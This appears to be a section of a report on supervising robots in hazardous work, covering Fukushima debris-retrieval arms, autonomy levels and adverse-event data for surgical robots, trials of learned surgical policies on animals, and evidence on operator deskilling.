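A safe stop for a robot often means locking its joints. The Fukushima arm's joint motors have brakes that hold when the power is off, so the arm keeps its position instead of dropping if the power fails. A permanent magnet pulls a metal plate against a fixed part of the motor, which locks the joint. Switching on the power cancels the magnet's pull, and a spring draws the plate away so that the joint can turn.

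In July 2026 one of these brakes would not release. Engineers found no electrical fault and concluded that the motor needed replacing. They had already replaced that joint's drive during maintenance, and it had passed tests on its own and on the assembled arm. The brake stayed locked, which is usually the safe way to fail because it prevents unwanted movement. But the same failure inside the reactor could have left the 4.6-tonne arm stuck in the only entrance.

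TEPCO found the fault during checks with the valve to the vessel still closed, so it could investigate without having to rescue the arm. The company has several plans for later failures:

- Operators monitor the current in each motor so that they can withdraw the arm before a worn part fails.
- When the arm stays inside the vessel, they leave it straight to make it easier to pull out.
- If the tip fails, they cut it off and recover the rest, which ends the investigation.
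- If both the arm and the two-armed robot fail, they may have to cut the arm away, which would take a long time.

Operators also practised emergency withdrawals and camera changes on a copy of the site, according to TEPCO's April 2026 status report. Such rehearsals matter as much for an autonomous robot as for a steered one, because oversight here requires a supervisor to be able to withdraw the arm as well as stop it.

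### Where the work repeats

Other nuclear jobs involve many similar objects, which makes practice and automation easier. In June 2026 TEPCO began moving fuel out of Unit 2's storage pool with remote-controlled cranes. By mid-August it had removed 28 unused fuel assemblies and 7 of the 587 spent ones, according to the Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) reports that workers said the job was going smoothly, and that one described practicing repeatedly with dummies of almost the same shape and weight. Software could be tested on the same dummies, but no one can make an accurate dummy of debris that hasn't been properly examined.

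The UK has set a target for repetitive glovebox work. Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues cite a 2021 strategy from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for sites such as Sellafield, which aims for robots to take over half of glovebox operations by 2030. An arm steered by an operator could count towards this target, so reaching it would not show that the work had become autonomous. The target is also no evidence that robots do the work well enough, and the commercial system in the team's own experiment was not ready to replace gloved hands.

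Work on automated handling in this field dates back to at least 2000. The paper cites a Lawrence Livermore system from that year for handling ceramic pucks and 2009 work on autonomous glovebox robots at Los Alamos. It gives no error rates for either, so these citations are better evidence of interest in automation than of its success.

Surveying for contamination may be a better first task to automate than handling. Most people in the glovebox experiment moved the probe from side to side, one row at a time, a pattern that is easy to program. Software could move the probe this way at a constant height while a person judged the readings and rescanned any doubtful square. To justify the change, a site should measure how many contaminated squares each method misses, including on uneven surfaces and around objects missing from the software's model.

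Sorting waste requires more care. If a robot puts an item in the wrong tray and someone catches the mistake when checking the tray, correcting it takes a few minutes. Once the site has sealed the container, correcting it means reopening the container and exposing people or machines to the contents. A person should therefore check the contents before sealing, even if software did all the sorting.

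### Japan's plan for AI-controlled robots

Fuel debris retrieval at Fukushima will eventually need to be far faster than it is now. TEPCO plans to begin large-scale retrieval at Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year at the earliest. Clearing 880 tonnes in 30 years would require removing an average of about 80 kg every day. If each grasp took 52 minutes, as it did in April 2025, one arm working around the clock could make about 27 grasps a day and would have to lift about 3 kg each time. This estimate doesn't allow for days spent withdrawing or repairing a device.

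In August 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported, in Ida's *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (2026), that the government and TEPCO would set up a consortium to bring AI into the cleanup. According to a Korean summary by Kim, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (2026), the plan concerns "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots autonomously, and debris retrieval is one intended use. The consortium should form by the end of 2026 and include AI startups, manufacturers and universities. METI intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work.

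The machines under consideration include drones that inspect buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut and remove pipes, and their risks differ greatly. A survey drone that crashes is usually a small loss, and people can examine its pictures before anyone acts on them. In March 2026 TEPCO flew a very small drone into the bottom of Unit 3's pressure vessel, and a 3D reconstruction from its images showed a hole up to 3 metres across. An arm that cuts the wrong pipe or jams in an opening could set back the whole cleanup.

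Speed is a good reason to automate movement, but a weaker reason to remove the supervisor. With 80 loads a day, one load would leave about every 18 minutes, so a person could spend a minute approving each one with little delay. Reviewing every small movement would take far longer. The AI could choose its own path between approvals, but the supervisor would then have to predict movements that, unlike the present arm's, nobody had tested in advance. Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues warned that neural networks also make it very hard to show a regulator that a nuclear robot is safe.

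Because large-scale retrieval is at least a decade away, engineers have time to test these robots outside the reactor. A team could bend a rail in the full-size copy so that it no longer matches the scan, switch off a camera and lock one joint. It should then record whether the AI stops before it touches anything, how long the supervisor takes to notice the problem, and whether the operators can get the arm back out.

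## Surgery: which steps surgeons keep and which machines now perform

Someone in an operating room can usually take over from a robot by hand, which nobody can do inside a damaged reactor. When a cable came loose during the Brazilian telesurgery operation, a surgeon at the bedside finished the procedure. However, a delay is more dangerous in surgery than in removing melted fuel, because tissue moves with every breath and a cut vessel keeps bleeding while the team works out what happened.

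### Teleoperation at a few metres

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a 3D picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controllers. Sensors track her hands, a computer converts their movement into movements of the robot's joints, and motors drive slim instruments inside the patient. The computer can scale the movement down, so that 3 cm at the controls becomes 1 cm at the instrument's tip. If her hands reach an awkward position, she can disconnect the controllers from the instruments, move her hands back and reconnect.

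Each instrument enters the body through a trocar, a tube set in a small cut, and has to pivot at that point. Sideways movement there would strain or tear the abdominal wall. The da Vinci's arms keep the pivot point fixed mechanically, whereas a general-purpose robot arm has to do so through software.

The console usually stands only a few metres from the patient, but the surgery is still teleoperation because the instruments move only when the surgeon moves them. Filtering out hand tremor adds a small element of shared control. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes the surgeon as controlling every movement of the da Vinci. The same is true when the surgeon operates from another city, as in the BMJ trial.

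The manufacturer, Intuitive, counted about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 and expected 13% to 15% more in 2026. At the end of 2025, 11,106 of the robots were installed (Intuitive, 2026), so each one did five or six operations a week on average. No other kind of teleoperation in hazardous work produces nearly as much experience.

### What US-cleared robots do by themselves

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 surgical robots and sorted them into five levels of autonomy.

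| Level | Robots | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | Carries out a preprogrammed task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | 3 | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | Performs most or all of an operation independently | None |

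These level numbers don't match those in other publications. Yang and colleagues' scale starts at 0, the level for a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at 3. A hospital that reads "Level 3" in a brochure should ask which movements the machine makes without the surgeon's hands controlling it.

None of the three Level 3 robots sews or dissects soft tissue. One is the bone-milling robot, another positions needles for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles. *Surgery 4.0* adds two examples outside that list. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, and the laser then carries out a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

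In most of these jobs, the target stays still or is easy to hold still. Bone is rigid, so a plan based on an earlier scan stays accurate once the robot has matched the scan to the patient's position. The surgeon can inspect the plan before anything moves, then watch for departures from it. She can approve much less in advance when operating on soft tissue, because it changes shape as soon as an instrument pulls on it.

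A robot can be cleared without being shown to be safer than a surgeon. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through a route that requires substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. Only 19 had clinical test data, although these included all three at Level 3. The count stops in December 2023, but *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) still reports that no system has reached full autonomy.

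### What the reports of harm can show

Unlike bomb-disposal robots, surgical robots have a public record of failures. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to search the FDA's adverse-event database for reports from 2000 to 2013. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) summarises their findings: 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million procedures, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007, reported injuries and deaths were fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

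Many of the malfunctions were hardware faults that could also occur if software controlled the robot. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%. Software and system errors accounted for 5%. An autonomous robot using the same instruments would need a way to detect a fallen fragment, which a surgeon may see on her screen.

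In 8.6% of the reports, an instrument activated when nobody intended it to. Surgeons can recognise such faults more easily under teleoperation because they know what they commanded, but they may not have time to prevent the harm. About one event in ten interrupted the operation. The team most often switched to a method without the robot, which was possible only because people who could use that method were in the room.

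The surgeon can also make a mistake while the robot works perfectly. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* describes a case from the same database in which a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died.

These numbers can't provide a reliable accident rate. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain events, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, and people can only report events they recognise. Under-reporting is a common problem in data of this kind, according to an appendix to Alemzadeh and colleagues' study, reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A report also doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

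The number of deaths and injuries found also depends on the search method. Business Insider's *Robotic Surgery Is More Dangerous Than Hospitals Are Letting On* describes an earlier study that counted 71 deaths and 174 injuries from 2000 to 2012. Alemzadeh and colleagues covered one more year and found twice as many deaths and eight times as many injuries. Injuries and deaths made up about 14% of their reports, but other researchers, who labelled 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software, classed 46% as harmful. The share of reports that involve harm depends on the sample, so this difference is not evidence that operations became more dangerous.

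The reported rate can still be used to estimate how much evidence an autonomous robot would need. To show with 95% confidence that it injures fewer than one patient in 1,200, its makers would need about 3,600 operations in a row without an injury. The true rate under teleoperation is probably higher than reported, so a fair comparison might need fewer operations, but still far more than any trial of autonomous soft-tissue surgery has included. The comparison would also have to cover the same types of operation, since reported harm was about twice as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology.

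### From marked tissue to learned steps

Autonomous work on soft tissue began with robots that followed an explicit plan. In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) performed keyhole surgery on a pig, stitching its intestine back together (Periop Leader, 2025). STAR used near-infrared markers on the tissue to find its target and a 3D image to plan where to place the stitches. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) credits early work of this kind with showing that a supervised robot can match or beat experts on precision and consistency.

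That result applies to sewing tissue that people had already prepared. The markers and the plan helped the supervisor by showing in advance where each stitch should go, but they also limited the robot to a controlled scene. Axel Krieger, who worked on STAR and its successor, compared this approach to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

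The successor learned from examples instead. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the tubes that connect a gallbladder to the body. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system's two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first, a planner, uses recent camera frames to issue an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". The second turns that instruction and the current pictures into about two seconds of movement. If the planner flags an error, it issues a correction instead, such as moving the right arm further right.

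The team trained the networks on about 17 hours of recordings in which people steered the robot. Some recordings began with deliberate mistakes, such as a missed grasp, so that the networks could learn to recover. The team then tested the system on eight pig gallbladders outside the body that were not in the recordings, and it completed all 17 steps on each.

The robot also made mistakes and corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans*. In one correction shown on the researchers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reached around both tubes before the planner redirected it to a single tube. A correction like this works only before the clip closes, and a planner that issues instructions every three seconds may sometimes be too late. In a separate accuracy test, the software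 chose the right type of correction 70% of the time.

Because the planner gives its instructions in words, a supervisor who reads "place second clip on left tube" knows what the robot is about to do and can object. People could also correct the robot by speaking to it. But the network that moves the arm can still carry out the right instruction badly, so the supervisor also has to watch the instrument.

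In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot took nearly 41% longer, but it moved less and its movements were smoother. The researchers had modified the robot's instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers speed and movement, but not whether either one's clips would have held.

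The software performed only part of the operation, despite ZME Science's headline. It did not open the abdomen or free the gallbladder from the liver, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, though the researchers tried red dye in place of blood. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The results show that software can recover from many of its own errors over a long sequence of steps, but they don't show how often it would fail to recover in a patient.

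### A learned policy that cut living tissue

In September 2026, a Korean team reported that a learned policy had made the cut in living animals, using two general-purpose robot arms to remove the appendix from rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). Surgical robots like the da Vinci record the surgeon's movements as a by-product of teleoperation, but ordinary hand-held instruments don't, so the team attached small sensors to hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon operating on four live rabbits.

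Filtering left 849 recordings, totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals, in which the surgeon made the cutting motions without switching on the electric current that divides the tissue. Only one attempt per animal used the current, so the policy had at most four real cuts to learn from.

The researchers then tested the policy on four other rabbits in a single day. The surgeon placed the instruments and compared their positions with the range in the training recordings before handing over control. The task had four phases: approach the appendix with the grasper, lift it, approach with the cutting instrument, and cut. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the software which phase the task was in, and could take back control at any moment. Within each phase, the policy chose the movements and requested the cutting current.

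The team calls this shared autonomy, but in this report's terms it is supervised autonomy, because the surgeon decided when each phase began and did not steer the instruments. Under fixed rules, the policy could turn on the current only if it output two strong enough activation signals in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, and an operator had armed the system and released a separate lock.

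| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software completed the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under software control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Position readings within training range at handover | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
| Largest drift from the pivot point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not given |

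In three animals, the policy went from the first approach to the finished cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In two of these animals, the surgeon handed over control even though two of the six position readings were outside the training range. The policy still finished the cut in both, but it's hard to know how far outside the range it could safely start.

In the fourth rabbit, one arm's joints were in an awkward configuration at handover. A safe stop that monitors joint limits halted the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

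Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth failure to the controller, not the policy. That distinction is fair when judging what the software learned, but a hospital has to count every operation the robot can't finish. The safe stop worked, and it came while the surgeon could still take over easily. Checking the arm's joints as well as the instruments' positions before handover might have prevented the failure.

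### Why the surgeon had to choose the phase

The researchers had originally built software to identify the phase from the camera image. During the rabbit operations, its estimate matched the surgeon's choice on 24.6% of the steps under software control, about the same as the 25% expected from choosing among the four phases at random.

The team had seen warning signs in earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, when the program's estimate jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds in half of the sessions. The program could only move forward through the phases, so it could not go back after wrongly estimating that it was time to cut. The camera images differed from those used to train it, a problem that might occur at any hospital with a different camera.

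Earlier simulations had shown that a wrong phase could make the policy fail. When the simulator supplied the correct phase, the policy lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue in 13 of 16 runs. When software trained on the demonstration video estimated the phase, only 4 of 16 runs succeeded, and the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its pivot rose from 19% to 50%.

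So the software was far better at carrying out a phase than at timing its start. A surgeon who only watched would have been supervising a machine that might cut at the wrong time. The keypress took little effort and left the choice of phase to someone who could tell how far the operation had progressed. The policy still depended partly on the faulty estimate, which it used for timing within each phase.

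Watching alone would also have been weak protection against a sudden wrong movement. The controller let the instruments move at up to 50 mm per second. At that speed, an arm would travel 48 mm before the nearby supervisor in the earlier calculation could stop it. To stop within 2 mm, it could move at only about 2 mm per second. The robot therefore needs fixed limits to stop fast errors, while the surgeon handles errors that develop slowly or that she can prevent by withholding approval.

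The team also compared versions of the policy by how closely they predicted the surgeon's recorded movements, a common way to test such software. As the researchers let more of the vision network adapt to the task, its predictions became more accurate, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous strain at the pivot rose from 6% to 69%. The accuracy a supplier reports on recorded operations may therefore be a poor guide to safety, and a more accurate system may even be more dangerous. The hospital needs results from tests in which the software's own movements change the images it receives next.

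### What four animals on one day can show

The trial showed that a learned policy can remove an appendix from a living animal, including applying the electrical current, when a surgeon prepares the scene and chooses the phases. It also tested the safeguards under real conditions, and the cutting jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the policy was using the current.

Three successes out of four can't establish a success rate, because the true rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 99%. All the operations took place on the same day with the same equipment, so the results don't show how the policy would perform with another hospital's camera. The researchers also didn't run a matching group in which a surgeon did the same steps by teleoperation.

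One result seems to favour the software. The robot was meant to stop if an instrument moved more than 5 mm from its pivot point, and every reading above that limit that day came while a person was teleoperating the arms. The largest deviation under software control was 0.84 mm.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the three completed runs total only 66 seconds of software control and began after the surgeon had put the instruments in place. People also dealt with whatever the software could not, so they may have worked for longer and in harder conditions. The paper doesn't report how long they teleoperated or how many readings exceeded the limit, so readers can't calculate comparable rates. It also doesn't report that any of those readings involved an injury.

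The finding still matters for the design of teleoperated robots, because a surgeon watching the instrument's tip on a screen may not notice strain at the abdominal wall, which is off screen. Limiting movement at the pivot can protect the patient whether a surgeon or software is steering, so there is little reason to reserve the limit for autonomous operation.

### Humanoid robots with a surgeon at the controls

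Two pig operations reported in Nature in July 2026 took the opposite approach, using new hardware but leaving the movements to a surgeon. A senior surgeon removed two gallbladders by teleoperating a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid that held ordinary surgical instruments in adapters fitted to its hands (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*).

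The surgeon completed both operations without switching to another method, although the second involved a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Steering time fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second, possibly because the surgeon had practiced or because the second animal was easier to operate on.

The measurements in UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* don't support a surgeon's claim, cited in the paper, that the humanoid was just as precise as a purpose-built surgical robot. When the researchers commanded the instrument to trace a circle 80 mm across, it strayed from the path by about 10 mm on average, whereas they put the accuracy of clinical robots at around 1 mm. In a standard peg-moving exercise, 13 surgeons and trainees took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid and 118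 seconds with a da Vinci, and they made almost five times as many errors with the humanoid. The humanoid did outperform hand-held instruments in the same exercise.

The delay from the surgeon's hand to the instrument was 156 ms, even without a long-distance link. That exceeds the 100 ms suggested earlier for fine work on a moving target, and a pig's abdomen moves as the animal breathes. The surgeon could compensate for some of the delay and inaccuracy by watching the tip and adjusting. This correction, which a preprogrammed movement would have lacked, helps explain how the arm could finish the operations even though it draws circles poorly.

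Even under hand control, the robot's base drifted and its motors sometimes overheated. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. It also had no suitable tool for applying clips, so people clipped the duct and artery by hand. Kim and colleagues had automated this step outside the body. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reports that two humanoids completed the second operation. But according to the paper, a second humanoid helped only briefly, during the first operation, and people provided most of the assistance at the bedside.

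Another teleoperated gallbladder operation on a pig shows that software can also stop a robot that a person is steering. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian steered for about half an hour after 18 minutes of practice in simulation. In that half hour, the software stopped updating the robot's position, and the team took 3.7 minutes to restart it. The researchers reasonably left this interval out of their analysis of the instrument's movements, but a hospital should count it because the patient might be bleeding while the surgeon cannot control the instruments.

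These trials can't show whether a surgeon or software is safer, because the rabbit and humanoid studies used different animals, operations and robots, and one measured seconds of work while the other measured most of an operation. They do suggest that teleoperation can get useful work from an inaccurate robot, whereas the learned policy depended on careful preparation and a narrow task.

### Which steps to hand over, and who should watch

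The best steps to automate in soft-tissue surgery are those that a surgeon can easily observe and reverse, such as moving the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026), software controlled the camera for entire operations on living subjects. Compared with a human assistant, the software gave a consistently better view and was associated with less workload. If the camera turns the wrong way, the surgeon notices immediately and can keep the instruments still. But she needs a simple way to retake control of the camera, because she can't oversee anything outside its view.

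Holding tissue is a reasonable next step for automation, but the evidence is less mature. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot assistant to grasp a piece of bowel where the surgeon pointed with an instrument, pull it straight and hold it. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. Two general-purpose robot models failed every time, and one made erratic movements that the researchers considered dangerous.

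Mazza and colleagues' reviewers judged success from the final image, so an attempt that bruised the bowel could still have counted as a success. A hospital should see measurements of pulling force and tissue damage before using such an assistant on patients. The robot should have a fixed force limit, and the surgeon should be able to make it release its grip, because freezing could be the wrong response if the robot is already pulling too hard.

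*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) concludes that a robot could feasibly do a similar job, managing the thread while a surgeon sews. In both cases, the surgeon is already looking at where the robot is working, so she is more likely to notice a mistake than someone whose only task is to watch a reliable machine.

For bone milling and other planned work on a fixed target, it is already established practice to let the robot make the movements. The surgeon should approve the plan, confirm that the robot has matched it to the patient's actual position, and then watch with a working stop control. If the match were off by 5 mm, the robot would cut the wrong bone even with a perfect plan, and the surgeon might not notice the error by watching the tool follow its programmed path.

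In ordinary practice, surgeons should still clip and cut soft tissue themselves. The existing results justify further closely supervised trials in which software positions the instrument and the surgeon approves each clip or cut once she can see what lies between the jaws. In gallbladder surgery, the most important check comes before any clipping. Surgeons clear the surrounding tissue until they have the critical view of safety, which lets them confirm which two structures enter the gallbladder. A surgeon should make that identification even if software then places the clips.

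Ten seconds of checking at each of the 17 steps in Kim and colleagues' procedure would add less than three minutes. Trials should record every time the surgeon refuses approval, every takeover and every correction the software makes, since an operation can be completed despite all of them. Trials also need a surgeon at the table who can finish the operation by hand, as one did for the fourth rabbit.

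## Keeping operators able to take over

Keeping a person in reserve depends on that person's skill, but it can also cause deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided because a machine has been doing it or helping with it. The surgeon who finished the fourth rabbit operation by hand had steered instruments regularly. If robots removed appendixes for ten years, the surgeon on duty by then might have watched hundreds of these operations and performed very few.

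### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge thought that people first lose their sense of when and how strongly to act. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one swings it back and forth around the target, as someone does when steering a gripper by a delayed picture. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from her own correction.

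The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Yet she takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

People also need time to work out what a machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the plant. A robot's supervisor may have only seconds, which is another reason for the robot to hold still, where that is safe, until the supervisor knows what happened.

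The first people to supervise an automated system have often learned the job by doing it manually, but their successors won't have. A site that tests new software with veteran operators may therefore learn little about how well operators will supervise it in ten years.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video, then used it on some days but not others.

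*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

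With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than before they had it. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Most of the adenomas they missed were probably less dangerous.

The software may not have caused the drop. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in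 Colonoscopy*, thought the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also pointed out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Chance may also have contributed. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be random. Most of the drop therefore came from five people whose rates had started unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raised the same possibility about the two centres with the largest drops.

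Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. If so, a reminder might restore their old habits without the retraining that a lost skill needs.

A longer study in Japan found no decline in adenoma detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with AI software in half of its examination units. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI held steady among doctors who started with low rates and improved among those who started with high ones.

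But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result reassuring but noted that the study left out beginners and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

In February 2026 the journal published an exchange of letters about the study. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors working without AI had found more high-grade adenomas than those using it, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it). The cancers averaged 21 mm across, too large for the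 software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed from the start.

The reply reports high-grade adenoma rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages are presumably shares of all growths found. AI helps doctors find more small growths, which lowers the share of serious ones even if doctors miss none of them. That part of the criticism is therefore weak, although the difference in cancers remains. The dispute is mainly about how well doctors search while the software is on, so it doesn't show that they lost skill.

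*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

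The colonoscopy studies are only indirect evidence about controlling a robot. The doctors always steered the camera themselves, so they got as much manual practice as before and never had to take over a movement that software had already got wrong. The findings apply more to a bomb technician whose software outlines suspicious objects than to one whose software moves the robot's arm.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

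An airline pilot's job is closer to that of a robot's supervisor, because pilots watch automation fly the aircraft and must be able to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but only two ever practised with all the flying aids off.

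The pilots' manual control was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Only one pilot completed that part without a significant error, and seven misjudged where they should have abandoned the landing.

The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such faults.

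| Pilots out of 16 | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | Wrong airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from course or height, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many were slow to act on it. During the wrong-airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session tended to have more trouble with this fault.

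This partly contradicts Bainbridge, since manual skills lasted better than she expected. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, so they can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. But they cite a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. They also warn that future pilots may not retain manual skills as well if training emphasizes them less.

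After a year of supervising, a robot operator may still steer well but struggle to work out where the arm is and why the software stopped.

### Learners who get too little practice

People can also fail to acquire a skill at all. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially clear on questions about diagnosing errors, which a supervisor also has to do after a failure.

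The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had. Lenharo also describes accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Teleoperation can deprive learners of practice too. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years observing robotic and open surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 US teaching hospitals. Trainees learned open surgery by gradually doing more of the operation, but they had a much smaller role in robotic surgery. Beane explained on Robohub that this was mainly because the da Vinci robot lets one surgeon do most of the work.

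A trainee told Beane that when a senior surgeon takes back the robot, control is "completely taken away", whereas in open surgery "you're still working". Beane reported in Medical Xpress (2018) that very few trainees learned robotic surgery well, yet all were legally allowed to perform it when they finished training. He told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery. He observed only surgery with the da Vinci robot, mostly in urology, and training may have improved since.

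Some skills may also become less necessary. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained on robots wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. But this is one surgeon's account, and in the older US reports of robot malfunctions, teams that had to interrupt an operation most often switched to a method without the robot. A hospital should therefore maintain a skill for as long as its backup plan depends on it.

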